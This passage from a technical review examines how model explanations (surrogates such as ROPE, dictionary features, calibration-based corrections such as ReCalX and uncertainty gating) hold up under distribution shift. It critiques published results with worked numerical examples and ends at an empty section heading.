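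If both features are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of ρ, the fidelity is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Changing only the inputs, with the same model and surrogate, lowers the fidelity to 80% at a correlation of 0.8, to 67% at 0.5 and to 50% when the features are independent.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate that does best under the worst shift in a chosen range. If B is the model, E the surrogate and δ a shift applied to every case, the ideal surrogate minimises

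max over δ of the average of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

where ℓ measures the disagreement between the two. This is hard to compute, so ROPE chooses the worst δ separately for each case and minimises the average of those losses. The result is an upper bound on the original quantity, because choosing a shift for each case can only make the total worse. No feature may move by more than a set amount, and there is also a limit on the total movement of all features.

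In the example above, let the case be (0.3, 0.3) and δ be (0, −0.5). The model predicts 0 for the resulting point (0.3, −0.2), while the surrogate still predicts 1. The search therefore penalises the surrogate that relies on x₁ and favours one that uses x₂. Like interventional removal, it queries the model on combinations of feature values that the data may not contain. Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that if the average worst-case error is at most η, a small change in a single feature changes the surrogate's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most 2η on average.

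They tested ROPE on records of bail outcomes, school performance and diabetes diagnoses. For each dataset, they built surrogates of a five-layer neural network from one subgroup, such as defendants in one state, and tested them on another. The baselines were LIME, SHAP and MUSE, an earlier method that imitates a model with a set of rules. The table gives fidelity on the original and shifted subgroups.

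| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several linear models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

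The single linear model has the smallest percentage drop in fidelity, the measure Lakkaraju and colleagues emphasise, but its fidelity was already low before the shift. On the shifted bail data, it agreed with the network on 59% of cases, no more often than MUSE and less often than LIME. A useful control would be a surrogate that always predicts the network's most common class. If the network predicts "low risk" for 60% of defendants, this surrogate gets a fidelity of 0.60 without explaining anything.

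The versions of ROPE with several surrogates had the highest fidelity on all the shifted data. This is good evidence that such explanations transfer better, but the adversarial objective may not be the only reason. LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions, so Lakkaraju and colleagues selected a few representative cases and applied each case's explanation to the inputs closest to it. ROPE instead fitted each surrogate to a cluster of cases. Isolating the effect of the adversarial objective would also require testing clustered surrogates trained without it.

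They then used synthetic data to change the correlations between features, the features' means, and their variances, each time with 5,000 cases and 2 to 10 features. When correlations changed, ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 10%. MUSE lost the most fidelity, followed closely by LIME and SHAP. When means or variances changed, ROPE still did best, but LIME and SHAP were closer to ROPE than to MUSE.

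The poor results of LIME and SHAP under changed correlations are consistent with the two-feature example. But the labels in the synthetic data were random, so the network had no pattern to learn, and the size of the drops may not indicate much about how large they would be for useful models. The description of the correlation experiment also cannot be quite right, because it gives every pair of features the same correlation, drawn from between −1 and 1, and ten features cannot all have pairwise correlations below about −0.11.

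In another test, the model was itself a logistic regression, so its true weights were known. The test measured how far the surrogate's weights were from the model's when explanations were built from the shifted bail data. The distance was 2.69 for ROPE, 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. Comparing weights gives stronger evidence than agreement on predictions, because it would expose a surrogate that used the wrong feature. ROPE could in principle have matched the weights exactly, but part of the distance may be harmless, because doubling all the weights and the intercept of a logistic regression makes its predicted probabilities more extreme without changing its predicted classes.

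### A surrogate that predicts better than the model

A surrogate can also become more accurate than the model it is meant to explain. In *Faithful to What*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. He fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions and measured its fidelity as R², the share of the variance in those predictions that the surrogate reproduces. He then tested both models on the lowest and highest 10% of the income range.

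| Income group | Fidelity to the network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

At the top of the range, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, although its fidelity was about the same as in the middle. Its predictions must have differed from the network's in ways that happened to bring them closer to the true prices. This does not make it a better explanation of the network, because it partly hides the network's errors.

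Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity at the bottom of the range to highly nonlinear behaviour in the network. A surrogate fitted to the middle could also fail there because the network is linear at the bottom but has a different slope. R² also depends on how much the predictions vary within a group. Suppose the network's predictions have a standard deviation of 1 in the middle and the surrogate is typically off by 0.59, which gives an R² of 0.65. If the standard deviation at the bottom is only 0.5 and the surrogate is off by 0.42, R² falls to 0.29 even though the surrogate is closer to the network in absolute terms. A comparison across a shift should therefore include the absolute difference between the surrogate's and the network's predictions.

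High fidelity does not guarantee accurate predictions on ordinary data either. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. If the network had predicted the correct average cost for every kind of patient, its best linear surrogate would have been the best linear model of the costs. The gap between 67% and 78% therefore suggests that the surrogate copied systematic errors in the network or fitted the network poorly.

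### Dictionaries of internal features

The dictionaries from the first section are a more complex example of applying an existing explanation to new inputs. For language models, researchers train these dictionaries on ordinary text. An encoder determines which features are active, and a decoder gives each feature a direction. The sum of the active features' directions should approximate the model's internal activity.

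*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* measures how poorly the old dictionary directions fit the activity on shifted text. It compares the r directions that account for most of that activity with the r main directions of the dictionary. If Π_new and Π_dict are the projections onto the spaces spanned by these two sets, the "faithfulness gap" is Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries.

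Let M be the matrix of average products between pairs of internal activations, and let γ be the difference between its r-th and (r+1)-th largest eigenvalues. If the dictionary fits the ordinary text perfectly, the paper proves that

Δ ≤ (2/γ_old) × ‖M_new − M_old‖

A small shift in the activity can cause only a small gap if the r main directions clearly stand out from the rest. The paper also proves that the extra activity lost by using the dictionary's directions instead of the best ones lies between γ_new/2 × Δ² and (λ_max − λ_min)/2 × Δ², where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new.

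We can check this in two dimensions. Suppose the dictionary has one main direction, the shifted activity's main direction is 30 degrees away, and M_new has eigenvalues of 4 and 1. The gap Δ is √2 × sin 30° ≈ 0.71, so Δ² is 0.5. Both bounds equal 3/2 × 0.5 = 0.75, and so does the actual extra loss, (4 − 1) × sin² 30°.

The bounds concern how much activity the directions can capture, and don't guarantee that each feature has the right direction or that removing it has the right effect on the model's output. The paper's method first rotates the dictionary onto the new main directions, then refits the decoder to the shifted activity, leaving the encoder unchanged. The table shows each step's effect on results for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on prompts designed to induce false statements. Comprehensiveness here is the normalised drop in the model's logit after removing the top 32 features.

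| Adaptation | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but gave the worst comprehensiveness, so the gap alone is a poor measure of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness was probably poor because rotation puts the decoder's directions in the right subspace without ensuring that they match the features the encoder activates. Refitting corrects this. The combined method also reproduced the activity more accurately, so its higher comprehensiveness is less likely to have come merely from removing more of the activity.

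The improvement was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, where comprehensiveness rose from 0.789 to 0.794. The main language-model results compare the methods only on shifted text, so they show how much adaptation helped but not how much the shift had reduced faithfulness.

The method needs only about 2,000 internal activations from shifted text and no labels. Surrogates don't need labels either, because they are trained to imitate the model's own predictions. If enough shifted cases are available, we can refit an old explanation before anyone knows the correct answers. But refitting can also make an explanation worse. When the researchers trained a new dictionary for GPT-2 Small from scratch on the shifted prompts, comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.53.

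## When confidence and explanations fail together

A shift in the inputs could make both a classifier's confidence and its explanations unreliable, and a user would then get a bad explanation with high confidence attached. Low confidence could not be relied on to flag such cases. A reliable flag would be useful because most classifiers already return a confidence with every prediction, while testing whether an explanation is faithful or stable takes many extra queries to the model.

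### The argument for a shared failure

The argument has four steps:

1. Away from the training data, a model's output is an extrapolation that the data do little to constrain.
2. We calculate confidence from that output.
3. Attributions are differences or slopes of the same output.
4. A single shift can therefore spoil both.

The first step is true of many shifts but not all. The models f = x₁ and k = 11x₁ − 10x₂ disagree at (1, 0), which breaks the pattern x₁ = x₂ in their training data, but agree at (3, 3), which follows it. An extrapolation can also be correct, for example if a square metre adds as much to the price of a farmhouse as it does to the price of a flat.

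The second step holds for the probability that a classifier normally reports. Other uncertainty measures use extra information, such as disagreement among several models or distance to the nearest training cases. These measures can rise while the classifier's probability stays close to 1.

The third step is right but incomplete, because confidence depends on the output at one input, while an attribution also depends on the output at altered copies, at a baseline or at points very close by. The output can be well determined at the input but arbitrary at the copies, as with the three models that all gave "wonderful" a probability of 0.98 but gave different outputs for the mask token.

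The fourth step uses "spoil" in two senses, because we judge confidence by how often the predictions are right and faithfulness by whether the explanation matches the model. Suppose f and k produce logits, and f's probabilities are correct. At (1, 0), f has a logit of 1 and a confidence of 73%, while k has a logit of 11 and a confidence of 99.998%. k is badly overconfident, but its attribution of (11, 0), against a baseline of (0, 0), is exactly right because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 11 to k's logit.

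Unreliable confidence therefore doesn't make an attribution unfaithful. The shift only makes k's attribution poor evidence about the world, where x₁ should get a score of 1.

Some methods, such as conditional removal, projected gradients and reused surrogates, lose faithfulness under shift because they bring information from the old data into the explanation. When a pattern in that data no longer holds, the same change can make the model overconfident and make the explanation wrong about the model. Plain gradients and interventional removal with a stated baseline do not bring in this information.

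### Changing the confidence but not the ranking

Temperature scaling shows that confidence and attributions can come apart. It divides all the logits by the same number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident but never changes which class it ranks first. Researchers choose the temperature using labelled cases not used in training.

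With two classes, a logit difference of 4 gives 98% confidence at temperature T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. If the gradient of that difference is (2, 3) at T = 1, it becomes (1, 1.5) at T = 2, so the second feature still ranks first. Dividing the logits by a constant can correct a model's overconfidence, but it doesn't change how the logit gradients rank the features.

Methods that query probabilities can give a different ranking. Suppose we explain why a classifier sees a sparrow by covering first the bird's back and then its beak. The logits are made up:

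| Photograph | Logits for sparrow, greenfinch, thrush | Sparrow probability, T = 1 | Sparrow probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8, 0, 0 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Back covered | 8, 6, 0 | 0.881 | 0.721 |
| Beak covered | 8, 5, 5 | 0.909 | 0.691 |

At temperature T = 1, the occlusion scores are 0.12 for the back and 0.09 for the beak. At T = 2, they are 0.24 and 0.27, so the beak ranks first. The ranking changes because covering the back produces one strong alternative to sparrow, while covering the beak produces two weaker ones, and a higher temperature gives weaker alternatives more influence. Both rankings are faithful to the probabilities they explain.

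With only two classes, covering one region at a time cannot reverse the order, because the probability always rises with the logit difference. Shapley values can still reverse it if there are at least three features, because they average over copies of the input with different numbers of features removed.

Explanations can also change while confidence stays the same. Jain and colleagues' LIME rankings for ResNet-50 changed with the colour used to cover patches, but that colour cannot affect the network's confidence in its prediction for the intact photograph.

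### Calibration on altered copies

If a method queries probabilities, it matters whether those probabilities are reliable on the altered copies. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, studied this first for the importance of features across a whole dataset. They define the predictive power of a set of features S as the amount by which the model's average loss falls when it sees those features instead of a fully altered input. The loss on each case is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. They prove that

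predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias measures how far the model's prediction on a fully altered input is from the actual class frequencies. The information term measures how much the predictions made from S reveal about the label. The last term measures how far the probabilities predicted from S are from the true ones.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the model gives each 50% on a fully altered input, so the baseline bias is zero. When it sees only a person's income and age, it is right 70% of the time but always 95% confident. The information is 0.08 and the calibration error is 0.32, so the predictive power is −0.24. Income and age look worse than useless, although they help to predict the label. If the model's confidence were 70%, their predictive power would be 0.08.

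This is a good argument for calibration if we want to know which features are informative. It has less to do with faithfulness, because the overconfident model does become 95% confident when given income and age. An attribution that shows this increase describes the model correctly.

Decker and colleagues also prove a bound for explanations of single predictions. It limits the distance between the model's explanation and an "ideal" one, which is the explanation the model would have if it were perfectly calibrated on every altered copy. With probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference per feature is at most

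2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 log(1/δ))

At 95% certainty (δ = 0.05), the bound's second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them is at most 4. For Shapley values, the bound would therefore hold at this level of certainty however bad the calibration was. The ideal explanation also belongs to a differently calibrated model, so a large distance from it would not show that the explanation is unfaithful to the original model.

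Decker and colleagues replaced parts of ImageNet photographs with zeros and measured calibration at different levels of damage. Their remedy, ReCalX, uses a separate temperature for each level, so copies with 10% of the image missing get a different temperature from copies with 80% missing. They fitted the temperatures on 200 labelled photographs, with ten altered copies of each at every level. The table gives the largest calibration error across all levels.

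| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on intact images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

A single temperature made the vision transformer worse. It also increased the largest error in seven of eight tests on tabular data. This may be because a model can be underconfident on ordinary cases and overconfident on altered ones. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which raises the confidence of every prediction, including those that were already too confident.

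ReCalX also made explanations more stable. For the vision transformer, LIME's average sensitivity to tiny changes in the image fell from 1.50 to 1.16. Sampling noise could have affected that comparison, but sensitivity also fell for feature ablation, which removes one part at a time and uses no sampling.

The evidence that the explanations became more accurate mostly concerns the data. On an electricity price dataset, removing the three features that ReCalX ranked highest and retraining raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking. Like ROAR, this test shows which features are informative, not which ones the original model used. The earlier paper *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) tested plausibility by comparing attribution maps with the regions people consider important. For DenseNet,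 the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.16 to 0.24 with Shapley values.

ReCalX can even introduce an error. It assigns the same temperature to all copies with a similar share of missing features, so copies missing important features can raise the temperature for copies missing irrelevant ones. Suppose a loan model ignores a column, and its logit is 2.2 with or without it. If the temperature is 1 for the full record and 2 for copies with one column missing, removing the ignored column lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.75. This gives the column an occlusion score of 0.15 when it should be zero. Qiu and colleagues' inlier score had the same weakness.

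ReCalX has the same problem on shifted inputs as the MCal correction for missingness bias, because it learns its temperatures from ordinary cases. A classifier may be overconfident by a different amount on a half-covered sweet pepper than on a half-covered sparrow, so a temperature learned from one may not suit the other.

### Uncertainty and the stability of explanations

Users also need to know which individual explanations to distrust. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose using epistemic uncertainty to identify them. They argue that explanations become both unstable and unfaithful in regions where uncertainty is high. If a prediction's uncertainty is above a threshold, a system can either skip the explanation or switch to a more thorough method.

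They used four tabular datasets, on wine quality, dry bean varieties, rice varieties and protein location in *E. coli*. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and two kinds of boosted trees on each dataset. For the random forest, they measured uncertainty as the variance of predictions across its trees. For the neural network, they switched off random units 50 times and measured how much the prediction varied. Boosted trees have no uncertainty measure that is quick to compute, so they used the uncertainty from a separate random forest.

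First, they altered the inputs by increasing amounts and compared explanations before and after with Kendall's tau. At each level, they averaged tau and the uncertainty over up to 100 cases, then calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across the levels. Most correlations were below −0.6. In a similar test on 100 photographs of tomato leaves, the correlation was exactly −1 for both integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

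These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The tomato test had seven levels of noise. If uncertainty rises and stability falls at every level, the rank correlation has to be −1, even if the two are unrelated among photographs with the same amount of noise. File size would give the same result as long as noisier photographs have larger files. The test shows that noise affects uncertainty and explanations, but a user needs to know which of two equally noisy photographs has the worse explanation.

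In their second test, Mikriukov and colleagues sorted the cases in three of the datasets by the uncertainty of the unaltered input, took 50 each from the low, middle and high thirds, and added the same amount of noise to all of them. SHAP rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, slightly less so in the middle group and much less so in the high group. This pattern held for all three datasets and all three amounts of noise, and it is the best evidence in the paper.

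It is less clear whether the result shows anything specific to epistemic uncertainty. If every tree in a forest votes 0 or 1, and a share p votes 1, the variance across the trees is p(1 − p). With 60 of 100 trees voting 1, it is 0.24; with 95, it is about 0.05. In that case the variance depends only on the forest's confidence and cannot distinguish an unfamiliar wine from an ambiguous one. Mikriukov and colleagues' trees had up to 15 levels, deep enough to give many predictions near 0 or 1, so variance and confidence probably overlapped a lot. Comparing the two would show whether the variance adds anything, but they do not report this comparison.

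Near the boundary between two classes, some of the instability may also be faithful to the model. The beans belong to seven varieties, and the attributions were for the predicted variety. If noise changed the prediction, the explanations before and after may have been about different varieties.

### Dropping the most uncertain half

Mikriukov and colleagues then simulated a system that withholds explanations. They made noisy copies of 500 test cases at ten noise levels, pooled them and dropped the half with the highest uncertainty. The table shows the average tau between the explanations of the noisy and original inputs. The SHAP results are for a random forest and the LIME results for a neural network.

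| Dataset | SHAP, all cases | SHAP, most uncertain half dropped | LIME, all cases | LIME, most uncertain half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

SHAP improved a lot on beans and rice but only a little on wine, where LIME got slightly worse. LIME's stability on wine fell at each step as Mikriukov and colleagues dropped more cases, reaching 0.722 with 70% removed, though they describe it as nearly constant. They attribute the weak results on wine to uncertainty that varied little from case to case, perhaps because people's quality ratings are subjective.

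Part of the gain may come from pooling noise levels. Uncertainty was measured on the noisy copies, so the dropped half probably contained more of the noisiest ones, whose explanations had changed the most. Separate results for each noise level would show how well the filter picks out bad explanations among equally noisy inputs.

They also counted an explanation as stable if its tau was at least 0.7. The filter that dropped half the wine cases raised the stable share of SHAP explanations from about 64%, which we calculated from their figures, to 73.5%, but it also discarded 43% of the stable explanations. For beans, the filter raised the stable share from about 81% to 99.6%.

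The filter does save computation. LIME needed 5,000 queries per case and the uncertainty estimate 50, so withholding half the explanations reduced the total number of queries to 51%. Withholding a random half would have reduced it to 50%, because that requires no uncertainty estimate.

### Does low uncertainty mean a faithful explanation?

To test faithfulness, Mikriukov and colleagues took 50 cases with low uncertainty, 50 with high uncertainty and 50 chosen at random. They replaced each case's one to five top-ranked features with median values from the training data and measured the squared change in the model's log-odds. The change was much larger for the low-uncertainty cases, so they concluded that the explanations for those cases were more faithful.

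This doesn't follow, because confident predictions usually have more log-odds to lose. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of three features, and the attributions equal those contributions exactly:

| | Contributions | Log-odds | Squared change, top feature removed | Average squared change, random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident case | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 9 | 4.67 |
| Uncertain case | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.047 |

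Both explanations are perfect, but removing the top feature has 100 times the effect in the confident case. Dividing that effect by the effect of removing a random feature from the same case gives about 1.9 in both cases, which correctly shows no difference in faithfulness. Mikriukov and colleagues did not include this kind of control. Their "random" group consists of randomly chosen cases, and they removed the top-ranked features from those too.

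Measuring the change in log-odds does avoid saturation, which was their reason for choosing it, but it doesn't make confident and uncertain cases comparable.

In a further test, Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of random noise to the data, retrained the models and measured how much of the SHAP attribution went to the original columns. That share was larger for cases with low uncertainty, which they read as a sign of better explanations. However, a model can learn accidental patterns in noise columns, especially when there are ten of them for every real one, as in some of the tests. If it relies on those patterns for an unusual wine, a faithful explanation has to give the noise columns a high score. The result may therefore reflect differences in the model's predictions more than in the quality of its explanations.

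A direct test would use a model whose computation is known, such as the network with a planted dot described in the section on faithfulness tests. Researchers could measure the attribution's error and the model's uncertainty on each shifted photograph, then check whether the two rise together among photographs with similar confidence. Mikriukov and colleagues did not run such a test.

They also split each dataset at random and then altered the test cases, so their inputs were not shifted in the sense used here. Added noise is at most a transformed shift, and real wines from another region need not differ randomly from the old ones. They came closest to imitating a broken pattern when they shuffled up to a quarter of the columns between cases, which creates unusual combinations such as (1, 0) for the models f and k. The link between uncertainty and stability was weakest in this test, with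 correlations often weaker than −0.6. This suggests that the link may also be weak under real shifts, which often break the relationships between columns.

### Withholding explanations

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, had already proposed withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. They reason that an explanation describes the model, so it is relevant only where the model learned from enough data. Instead of the attribution, the user would see a notice that the model lacks training for this kind of case.

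For the remaining cases, they choose the type of explanation based on aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes and would remain even with more data. The user gets feature attributions if it is low and a counterfactual explanation if it is high. The counterfactual is the most similar training case from another class, which tends to be close by when the classes overlap.

They tested this on ten small tabular datasets with a seven-nearest-neighbor classifier. SHAP explanations were usually less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high. After rejecting the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, they recalculated the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability. With an epistemic uncertainty estimate based on nearby training cases, the correlation rose on eight datasets and stayed the same on two. On one of the eight, a set of 178 wines, it rose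 from −0.31 to 0.52. With an estimate based on a random forest, it rose on four datasets but fell on five.

This supports rejecting cases before using aleatoric uncertainty to choose an explanation, at least with the estimate based on nearby cases. It does not show that the rejected explanations were worse, because the correlation covers only the remaining cases.

For the rejection itself, Zhu and colleagues mainly offer two examples. The first is the most uncertain sample in a glass dataset. SHAP ranked its barium content and refractive index highest, and a plot of those two features shows that the sample is far from all the training data. The second is the most uncertain image in a set of handwritten digits, for a network they trained on only 2,000 of the 60,000 available images, and the image's counterfactual looks meaningless.

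Neither example shows an unfaithful explanation. The classifier classified the glass sample by finding its seven nearest neighbours, and an unusual barium content may well have determined which neighbours those were. SHAP's ranking of barium first could then be correct. The model's lack of training is a reason to distrust the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted this type of glass rather than another. An engineer trying to fix the model would want both pieces of information.

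Withholding the explanation makes more sense if the purpose is to learn about glass, because the model's behaviour around that sample depends on very little data. It also makes sense for attribution methods that fill in missing values from the old data, since these can become less faithful on such samples.

### When the warning fails too

An uncertainty filter can only catch inputs that its uncertainty measure flags as unusual. Far enough from its training data, a ReLU network makes predictions with almost full confidence, so a filter based on that confidence may not flag these inputs. Measures based on several models can also fail.

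For example, suppose a random forest learns to predict whether a home costs more than €500,000 from flats of up to 150 square metres, all within five kilometres of a station. Each tree splits the homes at thresholds between values in the training data, so no threshold is above 150 square metres or five kilometres. Every tree therefore puts a 300-square-metre farmhouse 40 kilometres from a station in the same group as a 150-square-metre flat at five kilometres, and the forest gives both the same prediction and uncertainty. If all the trees give the same prediction for the flat, they also do so for the farmhouse, and slightly altering the farmhouse changes neither the prediction nor its explanation.

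The farmhouse's explanation would pass a stability test and an uncertainty filter. It could also be faithful, because the forest treats the farmhouse like a large flat. But it would mislead anyone who used it to learn about farmhouse prices.

Using the forest to estimate another model's uncertainty, as was done for the boosted trees, could cause a different problem. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be unreliable in regions where the two models behave differently. On a shifted input, the forest's trees may agree with each other even though boosted models from separate training runs would disagree.

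Measuring an input's distance from the training data would catch the farmhouse but can miss other shifted inputs. If a table has 100 columns and a row breaks the usual relationship between only two of them, its overall distance from the training data may be ordinary. For images, researchers usually measure distance in a network's internal activity, and a network trained on birds may place a sweet pepper close to the cardinals. Combining distance with disagreement among models would catch more cases than either alone, but would still miss some.

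### Uncertainty estimates on newer models

Researchers often cite *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that shift damages calibration. More recent work has found better calibration in some models. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and cameras in new locations. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated on the shifted images than models trained from scratch, regardless of the correction method. Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration further.

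Roschewitz and colleagues improved the calibration of single models on shifted images by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, when fitting the temperature. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images was enough, and the method helped even for medical scans. However, it often made calibration worse on ordinary images, and it tended to hurt when they combined several models. In that case, calibrating each model with ordinary images before averaging them worked better.

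*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models had lower calibration error on some real shifted data than on ordinary data, while older models had higher error. The lower error doesn't necessarily mean that the models detected the shift, because calibration can improve without any change in confidence. A model that is 80% confident on ordinary images but gets 90% right is underconfident by ten points. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays the same, its calibration becomes perfect.

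Large pretrained models do not always stay calibrated either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such models on satellite images. Under heavy artificial cloud, one model had a calibration error of 0.400, and rescaling its confidence with a temperature fitted on clear images left the error at 0.403. Averaging several models helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which accounts for how similar an input is to the training cases, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud while accuracy stayed similar.

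Outside image classification, it is hard to recommend one method. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared methods for predicting quantities such as the strength of concrete, and found that their ranking varied across its seven datasets. Some of its results under the most severe shift are based on very few cases, about eight per training run for concrete. The findings from 2019 are too pessimistic for many current image models, but a good result on one kind of shift is still not a reason to trust the same method on another.

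These studies mostly test calibration on shifted inputs that have a correct answer, unlike a picture of a sweet pepper given to a bird classifier. They do not test explanations, and better calibration alone would not make explanations more faithful.

### Four combinations

A model's confidence can be sound or unsound whether or not the attribution is faithful. In the table, confidence is sound if it matches the model's accuracy on similar shifted cases. A rule that withheld explanations whenever the model's confidence was below 80% would withhold the faithful explanation of the sparrow and release the unfaithful explanation of the bank's decision.

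| | Attribution faithful | Attribution unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence sound** | A bird classifier is 65% confident on photographs from another continent and gets 65% right. Its explanation for a sparrow ranks the beak first, and the prediction does depend mostly on the beak. | The classifier is just as well calibrated on photographs taken at night. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give a blackbird's feathers a score of zero, although the classifier relies on them. |
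| **Confidence unsound** | The film-review classifier is 90% confident on car reviews but gets far fewer right. Its explanation ranks "unpredictable" first, and that word did cause the wrong prediction. | The tax rate falls to 30%, and the hidden term in the bank's model makes it almost certain about every applicant. The gradient projected with the old data still shows gender as the main factor, although income and tax now drive the decision. |

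## What people can conclude from explanations of shifted cases

When a model's confidence is unreliable, people may turn to the explanation to decide whether to believe a prediction. The explanation can help them if three conditions hold:

1. It is faithful to the model.
2. Explanations of right predictions usually look different from explanations of wrong ones.
3. The reader knows what evidence should count and can recognise it in the explanation.

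Faithfulness scores concern only the first condition, and a shift can break any of the three.

### An exposed error and a hidden one

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag the hospital puts on the X-rays. To extend the example, suppose the tag came from a clinic for severe cases, so nearly every tagged X-ray in the training data showed arthritis. A second hospital now puts the same tag on every X-ray, and the network gives a healthy knee a 97% probability of arthritis.

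Readers can't tell from the network's confidence that the prediction is unreliable, because the tag was excellent evidence in the old data. But a faithful map highlights the tag, and anyone who knows that the tag isn't a symptom can see that the prediction has no medical basis. The patient could still have arthritis, so the reader should ignore the prediction rather than assume the opposite.

Now suppose a network without this flaw receives an X-ray of a knee with an old fracture, and its training data included no such cases. It mistakes the damage for arthritis, again with 97% confidence. A faithful map highlights the joint, where a radiologist would look for arthritis. The map shows which area the network used but not how it interpreted that area, so it may make the radiologist more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

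### Judging a shifted case with old figures

We can calculate how much a sensible-looking explanation should change a reader's mind. If a is the model's accuracy, and r and w are the shares of right and wrong predictions whose explanations look sensible, then

P(right | sensible) = ar / (ar + (1 − a)w)

In this invented example, the model is right 90% of the time on familiar data, and its explanation looks sensible in 80% of the cases it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. After a shift, the model is right 60% of the time, and its explanation looks sensible in 70% of right cases and 60% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 familiar cases and 1,000 shifted cases.

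| | Right, sensible | Right, odd | Wrong, sensible | Wrong, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 720 | 180 | 40 | 60 |
| Shifted cases | 420 | 180 | 240 | 160 |

A reader who sees a sensible explanation and uses the old figures believes the model is right with probability 720/760 ≈ 0.95. For a shifted case, the correct probability is 420/660 ≈ 0.64. The reader would expect about 35 errors among the 660 shifted cases with sensible explanations, but there are 240.

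Most of this mistake comes from using the old accuracy. A reader who knew that accuracy had fallen to 60% but still used the old rates for sensible explanations would estimate 0.75. A reader who knew the new rates but not the new accuracy would estimate 0.91.

Explanations are also less informative on shifted data. On familiar data, a sensible explanation raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95 and an odd one lowers it to 0.75. On shifted data, a sensible explanation raises it only from 0.60 to 0.64 and an odd one lowers it only to 0.53. This can happen even if every explanation is perfectly faithful, because the network may use the right areas and still make the wrong prediction.

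A reader could count sensible explanations without knowing any correct answers, and here their share falls from 76% to 66%. But this share can stay the same even when accuracy falls. If the shifted inputs had produced sensible explanations for 80% of correct predictions and 70% of wrong ones, the share would have stayed at 76%, while the probability that a sensible-looking case was right would have fallen to 0.63. Detecting such a drop requires checking the predictions for some shifted cases. If accuracy were 60%, an estimate from 100 checked cases would usually be within ten percentage points of it.

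*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that laypeople's trust can depend on both the accuracy they are told and the accuracy they observe. People who hear that a model is "90% accurate" may therefore be slow to adjust their trust, especially if they rarely learn whether a prediction was right.

### What a null result leaves open

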